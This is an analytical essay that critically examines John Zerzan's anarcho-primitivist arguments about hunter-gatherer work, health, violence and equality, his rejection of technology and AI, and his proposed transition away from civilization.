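Sahlins's thesis of the original affluent society rested on very few counts of working time. In the best known, Richard Lee recorded the daily activities of a !Kung camp at Dobe, in Botswana, over four weeks in 1964. He found that adults spent about two and a half days a week getting food, at about six hours a day, which is the source of the 15-hour week.

Lee had counted only the time spent getting food. In *The !Kung San* (1979) he included other work, and counted about 17 hours a week on getting food, 6 on making and mending tools, and 19 on housework such as cooking, cracking nuts and fetching firewood. The total of about 42 hours, slightly more for men than for women, left out childcare.

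In *The Truth About Primitive Life*, Kaczynski uses the longer figure against the anarcho-primitivists, though he took it from another anthropologist's summary because he could not get Lee's work in prison. He says that Bob Black, an anarchist who liked Sahlins's thesis, had already admitted it. Kaczynski had also lived on wild food, and he is persuasive about the drudgery of hammering black walnuts apart and picking the shells clean. He says somebody could gather a day's supply in an hour and then spend most of the day getting the meat out.

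Sahlins's other main evidence came from two Aboriginal groups in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia. Kaczynski calculated that the first group worked about 26 hours a week and the second about 36, not counting firewood, childcare or moving camp, and noted that the first group had no children to feed. David Kaplan, in *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* (2000), made similar objections to the samples and definitions, and also questioned the word "affluent". The !Kung went hungry in some seasons, and Kaplan doubted that people who lose weight every year and complain about food have everything they want.

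None of this shows that farmers worked less, because their housework would have to be counted too. A fair test counts the work of both groups in the same way. Mark Dyble and colleagues (2019) came close to this among the Agta of the Philippines, some of whom still live mainly by foraging while others have taken up farming. The researchers recorded what 359 people in ten communities were doing at intervals through the day. Those who mainly farmed worked about 30 hours a week outside the home, and those who mainly foraged worked about 20. Women in the communities that farmed most had half as much leisure as women in those that only foraged. The communities may have differed in other ways, and even the foragers trade with rice farmers. Still, this is much better evidence for Zerzan than the 15-hour week.

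In 1996, Ross Sackett compared time studies from many societies and found that hunter-gatherers and small-scale gardeners both worked about six and a half hours a day, while people in intensive farming and industrial societies worked nearly nine. So the extra work seems to have come with ploughs and large fields, and Zerzan's claim that farming means more work holds only for that kind of farming.

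Kaczynski thinks the argument about hours misses the point. He accepts that at least some nomads probably had more free time than employed Americans do. He values their work because nobody gave them orders and it fed people they knew. Zerzan could have made the same argument without Sahlins's figures.

### Were they healthier?

This is the best-supported part of Zerzan's argument, at least when he compares hunter-gatherers with early farmers. In *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), Mark Cohen and George Armelagos collected studies of skeletons from about twenty regions, and most showed that health worsened as people took up farming. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people switched to maize, the later skeletons had more defects in their tooth enamel, a sign of illness or hunger in childhood, and more traces of anaemia and infection. Estimated life expectancy at birth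 fell from 26 years to 19.

Skeletal evidence can be misleading, however. James Wood and colleagues argued in 1992 that a bone lesion takes time to form, so a damaged skeleton may belong to somebody strong enough to survive an illness that killed others before it marked their bones. Farming populations also grew, which would put more infants in the cemeteries and lower the average age at death even if nobody's health had changed. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) partly avoided these problems by using ancient DNA to estimate how tall 167 prehistoric Europeans should have been, then comparing this with their bones. Relative to their predicted height, early farmers were almost four centimetres shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them. The result was only just statistically significant, but it is consistent with the older studies.

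In 2016 Abigail Page and colleagues suggested, again using evidence from the Agta, why people would take up a way of life that made them ill. Women in settled camps had more infections and lost more of their children, but they had so many more births that they still raised larger families. Farming could therefore spread without making anyone better off, and without the will to control that Zerzan's explanation requires.

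Zerzan makes life before farming sound safer than it was. He writes that Stone Age people were long-lived "once certain risks were passed", and he has a point about adults. Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan found in 2007 that hunter-gatherers who reached adulthood most often died at around 70. But childhood was the main risk among those he mentions in passing, and only about 57 per cent of hunter-gatherer children reached 15. Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson (2013) found that about 27 per cent died in their first year, and that the figure was nearly the same for historical populations that lived by farming and trade. So hunter-gatherers lost children about as often as people did almost everywhere before modern medicine.

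Some of Zerzan's details are not credible. He reports that Andaman children crushed nails with their teeth, that hunter-gatherer women could prevent pregnancy by being in tune with their bodies, and that they gave birth without pain. Kaczynski disputes the last claim by quoting Elizabeth Marshall Thomas, who lived among the Bushmen and described women biting their hands until they bled to avoid crying out. Zerzan also cites the nutritionists Stewart Truswell and John Hansen to show that the !Kung had no deficiencies. They found few vitamin deficiencies, but suspected that the !Kung were short partly because they got too few calories.

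### Were they peaceful?

Zerzan quotes Lee's remark that the !Kung "hate fighting", but Lee also collected accounts of 22 killings among them in the few decades before he arrived, most with poisoned arrows. In a population that small, that is several times the recent US murder rate. Zerzan says there was no aggression or violence among the Andaman Islanders, but Kaczynski quotes a description of their raids, in which attackers shot every man and woman who couldn't get away and took the children home to adopt.

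Single examples settle little, so researchers have turned to larger collections of cases. Samuel Bowles (2009) estimated from archaeological sites and ethnographies that war caused about 14 per cent of deaths among hunter-gatherers. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) looked only at nomadic bands and found 148 killings in 21 societies. One person acting alone committed more than half of these killings, and most resulted from private quarrels or accidents. Nearly half of the 148 occurred among the Tiwi of northern Australia.

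The two results differ mainly because the researchers chose different societies and defined war differently. Bowles's critics say some of his cases were settled or had been disrupted by colonists, while Fry's critics say states had already pacified some of the bands he used. Zerzan criticises Lawrence Keeley's *War Before Civilization* on similar grounds to Bowles's critics, and fairly, since many of Keeley's "primitive" warriors were farmers.

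People did kill each other before farming, though. Isabelle Crevecoeur and colleagues (2021) found wounds on 41 of 61 skeletons from a cemetery at Jebel Sahaba in Sudan that is at least 13,400 years old. Some of the wounds had healed, which suggests repeated attacks over years. Nomads probably still fought fewer organised wars than farmers did. Kaczynski thinks their violence was "relatively innocuous" compared with modern war, because they fought for reasons of their own. Zerzan could have defended a claim that limited, but he claims much more.

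### Were women and men equal, and who hunted?

Kaczynski's longest complaint was about equality between the sexes. He wrote to Zerzan four times asking for evidence of it, and says he got vague answers and some photocopies. One was a page from the anthropologist Nancy Bonvillain on the potential for equality in foraging bands. Zerzan did not send the pages where she describes male dominance among the Inuit, or the marriages of young !Kung girls to much older men. Colin Turnbull, whom Zerzan quotes on equality among the Mbuti, also reported that wife-beating was ordinary and even approved of. Zerzan replied that he had not found many credible sources that contradicted his outlook, which is hard to accept because some of the sources he used contradicted it.

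Kaczynski also chose his cases selectively. He relies heavily on the Siriono of Bolivia to show that hunter-gatherers worked hard and that wives were subservient, and he calls the Siriono closer to "purity" than the Bushmen or the Mbuti. But they are poor evidence about the Stone Age for either side. Morris says they had once been settled farmers, and epidemics had killed most of them not long before the anthropologist Allan Holmberg arrived in the 1940s.

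Recent research gives Zerzan some support on hunting. Randall Haas and colleagues reported in 2020 that a young woman in the Peruvian Andes was buried 9,000 years ago with a full set of tools for killing and butchering large animals. Abigail Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched accounts of 63 foraging societies and found women hunting in 50 of them. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the same material and objected that Anderson's team had miscoded some societies and had treated a woman who hunted once like women who hunted every week. Venkataraman's team accepts that women hunt, but concludes that in most places men do most of the hunting, especially of large game.

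Zerzan presents the Hadza of Tanzania as equals, yet they divide their work by sex. Men mostly bring in game and honey, while women dig tubers and pick berries. If the Hadza are equals, people can divide their work without anyone ruling anyone else, and the division of labour is not itself the problem. Zerzan quotes Turnbull making much the same point about the Mbuti, whose men and women had different roles "without any sense of superordination or subordination". Zerzan could still make the narrower claim that people gain power when they control something others can't get elsewhere. A shaman with sole access to the spirits might gain power this way, but a woman with a digging stick would not, because every other woman in the camp has one.

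### Did farming lead only one way?

In the next issue of Fifth Estate, Brubaker replied to "Agriculture" by accusing Zerzan of treating a Trobriand yam garden and a Roman slave plantation as points on a single continuum. The Trobrianders grew many of their best yams to give away, and ideally the recipient would let them rot, so this was hardly production for gain. Brubaker thought such gift-giving kept wealth moving and so held back the state, which could grow only once debt and accumulation had replaced the giving of gifts.

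Watson added that foraging and farming overlap. Hunter-gatherers burned forests to attract game and drove herds over cliffs. He also cited two desert oases about thirty miles apart in the borderlands of Arizona and Mexico. Naturalists counted more than 65 species of birds at the one where Papago farmers still planted, and 32 at the other, which the US Park Service had cleared of farming to make a wildlife refuge. One pair of oases proves little about farming in general, but it is a fair counterexample to Zerzan's claim that farming always ruins the land.

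In *Zerzan Replies*, Zerzan (1988) answered that the more a tribal people farms, the more oppressive it is. He allowed that there might be exceptions, but after a year's reading he had concluded that "it really is that simple". He argued that few of these benign gardeners are left because societies that farm more tend to conquer those that farm less. This is his best point, since ancient DNA shows that farmers spreading from Anatolia replaced most of Europe's hunter-gatherers, whether or not the farmers' own societies were oppressive.

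His rule about degrees of farming has less support. Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2009) measured inequality in 21 small-scale societies on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. They counted skills and social ties as well as goods. Hunter-gatherers scored 0.25 and small-scale gardeners 0.27, while herders scored 0.42 and intensive farmers 0.48. As with working hours, the sharp rise comes well after the first gardens, roughly where Brubaker would have put it.

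Morris makes the same argument from archaeology, noting that people farmed for thousands of years before there were any states. He has also spent time with subsistence farmers in Malawi, and says they often enjoy the work and that women there are not necessarily subordinate. Zerzan himself mentions Çatalhöyük in Turkey for its many ritual rooms. Thousands of people farmed there for over a thousand years. Their houses were much the same size, there was no palace, and men and women ate much the same food.

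There are also exceptions in the other direction. The peoples of the Northwest Coast of North America lived by fishing and gathering, yet had chiefs, warfare and slaves. Zerzan answers that they had domesticated dogs and tobacco. But !Kung and Mbuti hunters, whom he considers free, also keep dogs. A likelier cause is the salmon, which came in huge numbers at known places and could be dried and stored, so that a family could own a fishing site and live off the surplus. Kaczynski saw that this is a problem for anarcho-primitivists, because where wild food was plentiful enough to make life easy, people tended to settle down, and then some of them grew rich.

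Bookchin thought hierarchy might be older still. At Sungir in Russia, people buried two children with ivory spears and thousands of beads, which he took as a sign that high-status families existed long before farming. The graves are now thought to be about 34,000 years old. A DNA study published in 2017 showed that the two children were not close relatives, so inherited rank is only one possible explanation.

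The anarchist anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow based a book, *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), on exceptions of this kind. In Fischer's summary (2023, in *Book Review*), they hold that people before farming "were not confined to small, egalitarian bands" and that farming was not an irreversible step towards inequality. Some peoples farmed for a while and gave it up, and some early cities show no sign of kings. A critical review in Times Higher Education, *The Dawn of Everything, by David Graeber and David Wengrow*, objects that this reverses Engels by putting property, religion and the state at the very beginning.

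Zerzan reviewed *The Dawn of Everything* in World Literature Today in 2022 and disputed two of its main examples. The book describes Poverty Point in Louisiana as a hunter-gatherer metropolis, but Zerzan says that there is little evidence of houses and that people there grew crops. The book also describes the Calusa of Florida as hunter-gatherers with a king, and he says they may have grown papayas and maize. His point about houses is reasonable, but most archaeologists think hunter-gatherers built Poverty Point. The Calusa lived mainly off the sea, so a little farming would hardly explain why they had a king.

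Near the middle of the review, he writes that domestication "does not always entail great inequality" and "deserves more study". In 1988 he had allowed for exceptions but insisted that the matter was simple. By 2022 he sounds less sure. In a review of *The Dawn of Everything*, Patrick complains that Zerzan's opponents Graeber and Wengrow never specify what went wrong with the freedoms they describe. Zerzan at least blames the division of labour, though he can't say what started it.

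## Why does Zerzan reject all technology, and what would replace it?

Zerzan also objects to machines because they depend on the division of labour. He thinks that anyone who wants a machine must also accept the mines, factories and chains of command that produce it, so changing who owns them would not free anyone.

Zerzan made his case against technology in April 1997 at a Stanford symposium where the other speakers mostly welcomed high technology. He introduced himself as the "token Luddite", after the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. In his talk, *Against Technology* (Zerzan, 1997), he argued that people who call technology neutral, a mere tool, avoid examining what it is, which they would have to do to call it good or bad. He suspected that most people who say "neutral" really believe "good".

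Zerzan starts from the moral rule that nobody can reach good ends by bad means, and the bad means here is the division of labour. He says that Marx saw this problem early on, then dropped it to ask which class owned the machines and how workers could seize them. If workers seized a steel mill, they would still need people to run the furnace, understand the metallurgy and schedule the ore. The profits would go to different people, but the experts would still know things that the furnace hands didn't, and the furnace hands would still have to work whenever the furnace needed tending.

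Many people who study technology would agree with Zerzan that it isn't neutral. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that an atomic bomb more or less requires a rigid chain of command, whoever builds it, while solar energy is more compatible with small democratic communities. But if technologies differ this much, denying that technology is neutral only commits us to judging each one separately, and some may turn out well. Zerzan condemns them all because they share one ingredient.

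Michael Albert, a co-founder of *Z Magazine* who wants workers and consumers to plan the economy together, thinks Zerzan blames technology for harm that institutions cause. In his view, corporations order machines that strip workers of skill and control because such machines are profitable, and people with different institutions would order different ones. He would also have everyone share the dull and dangerous jobs. Similarly, in *To Use or Not to Use AI*, he mentions earlier articles in which he described AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

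Jason McQuinn, an anarchist editor who admires much of Zerzan's work, disagrees with him about the division of labour. McQuinn thinks it alienates people only when it is forced, a view that fits the Hadza better than Zerzan's does. But he also thinks that more elaborate systems need more force, and that modern industry has long passed the point where free people would choose to run it. The dispute is therefore about how much of industry could run on volunteers. Albert is optimistic about this and Zerzan isn't, but neither has much evidence because nobody has tried it on the scale of a steel industry.

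### A stone tool and a phone

Zerzan accepts some tools. In VICE's 2014 interview *The Anarcho-Primitivist Who Wants Us All to Give Up Technology*, he approves of any tool "that anybody can make" but wants to avoid those that need specialists and a hierarchy to coordinate them. In Gizmodo's *Why Do the Anarcho-Primitivists Want to Abolish Civilization?*, from about the same time, he says that as the division of labour grew, people moved from tools to "systems of technology", which brought distance and reliance on experts.

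A sharp stone flake passes this test easily, because one person can make one within a minute by striking one cobble with another. Finer stone tools are harder to classify. Modern volunteers need many hours of practice to make a decent handaxe, so a good knapper is something of a specialist. Zerzan told VICE that obsidian is sharper than surgical steel, but obsidian comes only from volcanic areas, so most people would have to trade for it. At Nazlet Khater in Egypt, people were digging shafts and tunnels to get chert more than 30,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed.

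Fifth Estate's *John Zerzan's Twilight of the Machines* (2009) points out that Zerzan praises a 400,000-year-old spear as a sign of high intelligence without symbolic culture, and asks how people without culture would have taught each other to make one. They could have learned by watching and copying, as young chimpanzees do when they learn to crack nuts. That answer works for a spear but is less convincing for more complicated tools.

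By Zerzan's standards, a phone fails at every stage. The battery usually contains cobalt, most of which comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where some miners dig by hand and some are children. Only a few companies can make the chips, and the phone is useless without masts, cables and power stations. In his 2006 essay "Breaking Point?", Zerzan says that the "very toxic cell phone" has more to do with ruinous industrialisation in China and India than with the clean pages of *Wired* magazine. He makes the same complaint about activists who admire free software. His argument is most persuasive here, because even if a cooperative owned the phone company and gave the phones away, somebody would still have to mine the cobalt. He likes to quote a friend in Detroit who asks people whether they would go down the mine themselves.

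When Gizmodo's interviewer suggested that automation might free people from dangerous work, Zerzan replied that technological advances "have only meant MORE work". This is wrong for the industrial period, because annual working hours in rich countries fell from around 3,000 per worker in 1870 to well under 2,000 now. However, automation has not so far removed the need for miners in making phones.

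Zerzan's distinction resembles one drawn by Ivan Illich, a Catholic priest and critic of industry who wanted tools to stay under their users' control. But in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), Illich counted the telephone as a good tool because anyone with a coin could call anyone they chose and say what they liked. Both men's concerns seem reasonable, but Zerzan reaches the opposite conclusion because he looks at what it takes to make a telephone rather than what it lets people do.

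The anarchist publisher Chaz Bufe complained that opponents of technology rarely specify which technologies they would give up. Zerzan is more specific than most, since he offers a rule and says he would keep the lever and the inclined plane. But he seldom applies the rule to intermediate cases. It appears to exclude iron knives, which require a smith, ore and charcoal, and spectacles, which require glassmakers and lens grinders.

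### *Twilight of the Machines*

The 2008 book adds less about machines than its title suggests. *John Zerzan Is Running on Emptiness* (Josh, 2008), a review in the *Earth First! Journal*, described it as mostly repetitive, with a few essays that would become classics. Fifth Estate's reviewer thought Zerzan had written surprisingly little about technology for someone with his reputation, and preferred the essays on the origins of war, patriarchy, religion and cities. In one of the book's interviews, Zerzan concedes that speech may be half a million years old, which would place the free, speechless humanity he describes much further in the past.

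In the book, Zerzan argues that governments can respond to the crisis only with more technology and more force, and that each makes it worse. He thinks states might collapse suddenly after looking stable, as ecosystems can, and that people may abandon a state once it can no longer offer security. He calls giving up industrial life "a healing return" and wants people to learn from those who still live close to nature.

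This makes the way out seem less far-fetched than if he had to persuade billions of contented people to give up technology. But the forecast is hard to reconcile with his statement, in the same essay, that technological systems "never retreat, they only advance". They do sometimes retreat, as when people in Britain largely stopped using coins and making wheel-thrown pottery after Roman rule ended. This example should encourage him, but those people kept farming and came under new kings, and he wants to end both agriculture and government.

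Some of his evidence of crisis has also weakened. A 2006 study he cites found that the typical American had gone from three close friends to two in 19 years, and that the number with no confidant had tripled. Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin re-examined the survey in 2013 and traced much of the apparent rise in isolation to particular interviewers, who had recorded implausibly few names.

### From chess to chatbots

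Alan Turing, who helped found computer science, predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". In his Stanford talk, Zerzan stressed that this was a prediction about the use of words. He thought it was coming true because alienated people were growing more like machines, while artificial intelligence had made little progress beyond "a pretty good game of chess". Less than three weeks after the talk, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.

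Zerzan was right to admit that Turing probably had something else in mind. Just before the famous sentence, Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a person well enough to fool an average questioner at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes. He expected people to talk differently because machines would improve.

In *Numb and Number*, Zerzan (2013) extends his earlier criticism of counting to the digital age, which he calls "the ultimate reign of Number", in which algorithms increasingly predict and control what people do. He says that number, like technology, is not neutral. A fitness tracker turns breath and pulse into figures, so its wearer treats their own body as an object and loses touch with it. This is a fair worry, although a runner can read the figure and still notice being out of breath. He also cites shop assistants who can't work out change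 and a teenager who couldn't read a clock face as signs of lost skill, which seems inconsistent with blaming arithmetic and clocks for so much.

In 2014 Zerzan told VICE that AI researchers had only beaten people at chess, which was "just faster calculation" and neither intelligence nor consciousness. This understated the field's progress even then, because IBM's Watson had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He described AI to Gizmodo as one of the "very unhealthy fantasies" of people who want to improve the human species with technology.

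ChatGPT changed Zerzan's estimate of what machines can do. In Eugene Weekly, Zerzan and Artxmis (2023) accept that chatbots can produce essays, scripts and novels, but call this "a highly sophisticated machine operation, not actual thinking". They also credit Turing with predicting that people would become more machine-like, which Zerzan had offered in 1997 as his own reading.

Their more interesting suggestion is that symbolic culture may not be worth much if a machine can replicate it so easily. This follows from Zerzan's theory, but ease of copying is a poor guide to worth. A chatbot can write a decent letter of condolence, and the bereaved person will still care whether a friend wrote it. Zerzan could reply that the friend is what mattered all along, but the friend still needed the letter to reach someone far away.

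AI has now gone far beyond Zerzan's 2014 description. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that Mythos, a model made by Anthropic, can disrupt and defeat cybersecurity. That capability doesn't settle whether any machine is conscious. Zerzan told VICE that nobody knows what consciousness is. If so, he has no grounds to be as sure as he sounds that a machine couldn't have it, or that the brain is "nothing like a computer".

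Zerzan's recent writing discusses phones more than AI. *Zombie Time* (Zerzan, 2025) discusses smartphone addiction alongside drug addiction and blames an empty society for both. *What is Society?* (Zerzan, 2026) mentions AI once, alongside personal computers and smartphones, as having halved the time a new technology takes to spread. The essay calls technology "a basic target" and ends by praising the Lamp Club in New York and "other Luddite groups".

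Such groups have done well this year. Northeastern University's *What Would Ned Ludd Have to Say About Artificial Intelligence* notes that the *Wall Street Journal* declared a "Hot Luddite Summer" in 2026 and that young Americans are increasingly sceptical of AI. It is doubtful that they want what Zerzan wants, since someone can give up a smartphone and still want a refrigerator. The original Luddites didn't reject all machines either. An 1812 letter written in their name objected to "Machinery hurtful to Commonality", which is closer to Albert's position than to Zerzan's.

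### The way out

Zerzan's fullest account of how to leave civilization is *On the Transition*, a short postscript to *Future Primitive*. He would do away with borders, governments and hierarchy immediately. People could also start tearing up concrete straight away, an idea he credits to his late friend Bob Brubaker. They would grow their own food, at first inside the cities, using permaculture, a way of gardening that tries to imitate natural ecosystems. Later they would scatter seeds roughly at random and leave the cities, keeping something like a museum to show their descendants how grotesque life had been. Many would move to warmer places to save on heating. Gifts would replace buying and selling. Zerzan accepts that the factories couldn't all close at once, but wants people to get rid of them as fast as they can.

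Zerzan expects the upheaval to be fairly gentle, because he believes uprisings bring out joy and generosity. One of his examples is the 1992 Los Angeles riots, where he reports spontaneous sharing and a sharp drop in violence between races. But more than 60 people died in those riots, and looters and arsonists hit some 2,000 Korean-owned businesses. People do often help each other in disasters, but the riots are a very poor example of it.

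Noam Chomsky, the linguist and anarchist, said in a 2004 interview that he sympathised with primitivists but that they didn't realise they were calling for the deaths of millions. People in cities depend on the structures that primitivists would remove. Andrew Flood, an Irish anarchist, made the same objection at about the same time, estimating that foraging could support perhaps 100 million people at most, when the world had six billion.

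Flood's ceiling looks about right. Hunter-gatherers have mostly lived at well under one person per square kilometre, and the Earth has roughly 130 million square kilometres of ice-free land. Even at one person per square kilometre, deserts included, the population would be 130 million, compared with more than eight billion today.

In the postscript Zerzan replies that this "overlooks many potentialities". He argues that huge numbers of people in pointless or harmful jobs could grow food instead, and that small plots can give large yields without specialists. This is a reasonable defence of gardening up to a point, but Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that factory-made synthetic nitrogen fertiliser was feeding nearly half of humanity. Beans and manure could replace some of it. However, Zerzan sees gardening as only a stage, because he says that "agriculture itself must be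 overcome", and the objection is about what comes afterwards.

His better answer is to go slowly. He thinks that civilization will end anyway, so it would be wiser, as Eugene Weekly summarised him in 2026, to "walk slowly, hand-in-hand into primitive oblivion" than to wait for a catastrophe. The population could shrink without anybody being killed. If women had one child each on average, every generation would be about half the size of the one before, and the population would fall from eight billion to 100 million in around two centuries. But people would need farms, transport and probably factory-made contraceptives for most of that time, so they would live with half a revolution for generations. This conflicts with the postscript, in which Zerzan quoted a slogan from Paris in 1968, "Quick!", and warned that half a revolution would only preserve domination.

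The argument then depends on whether collapse is coming, which Zerzan mostly takes for granted. If it is, a planned descent might save billions of lives, but otherwise people would be giving up a great deal to avoid something that was never going to happen.

### Medicine and disability

A slow descent does not help people who need modern medicine to stay alive. Roughly nine million people have type 1 diabetes. Before doctors began injecting insulin in 1922, most patients died within a year or two of diagnosis. Children will go on developing the disease however small the population becomes. Making insulin requires laboratories, or at least slaughterhouses and chemists, and storing it requires refrigeration.

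The postscript offers herbs and unprocessed food for "minor exigencies", because Zerzan believes that disease was "generally nonexistent" before civilization. He suggests that cancer comes from a general madness in society. But researchers reported in 2016 that a toe or foot bone from Swartkrans in South Africa, about 1.7 million years old, shows signs of a malignant tumour. Hunter-gatherer children also died in large numbers.

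Gizmodo's interviewer asked Zerzan how he could persuade anyone to give up vaccines, pain relief and anaesthesia. He said that reality would convince people, or not, as life got worse. He granted that modern people live longer, but questioned the quality of those years. He didn't offer to keep vaccines, and by his rule they should go, since nobody can make one alone. A stronger answer would have been that scattered bands would need fewer vaccines than cities do, since measles, for example, dies out unless it has a few hundred thousand people to circulate among. But cities would still need vaccines while they shrank over two centuries.

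In 2026 Eugene Weekly pointed out that disabled people who rely on technology might have no place in Zerzan's future. His printed answer was about infant mortality. He called it "not a pleasant fact", said he didn't know whether it was avoidable and saw no point in "making a perfect fantasy" of the past. This is more candid than the postscript, but it still gives someone who relies on a ventilator no reason to support him.

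### Learning to live without it

Zerzan places most of his practical hopes in rewilding, or relearning how to live from wild land. He told VICE that people would hardly be eager to pull down civilization if they didn't know how to live without it, so they had to start learning which plants are edible and how to make stone tools. He admitted that his own skills were "pretty deficient". In 2021 he could not say how people might steer away from civilization. In 2026, while growing vegetables, which he called "practicing domestication in my backyard", he told Eugene Weekly that he wasn't sure how the change would look.

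Zerzan gave the VICE interview over Skype and has broadcast on the radio for more than 25 years. When a radio host told him that consistency required him to live in a cave, he agreed, but said that then they couldn't be having the conversation. He thinks people who want to change society have to take part in it, and "if you want to call it hypocrisy, OK". His use of technology doesn't make his criticism of it wrong. But he evidently believes that broadcasting can do some good, which seems to conflict with his argument at Stanford that bad means can't produce good ends.
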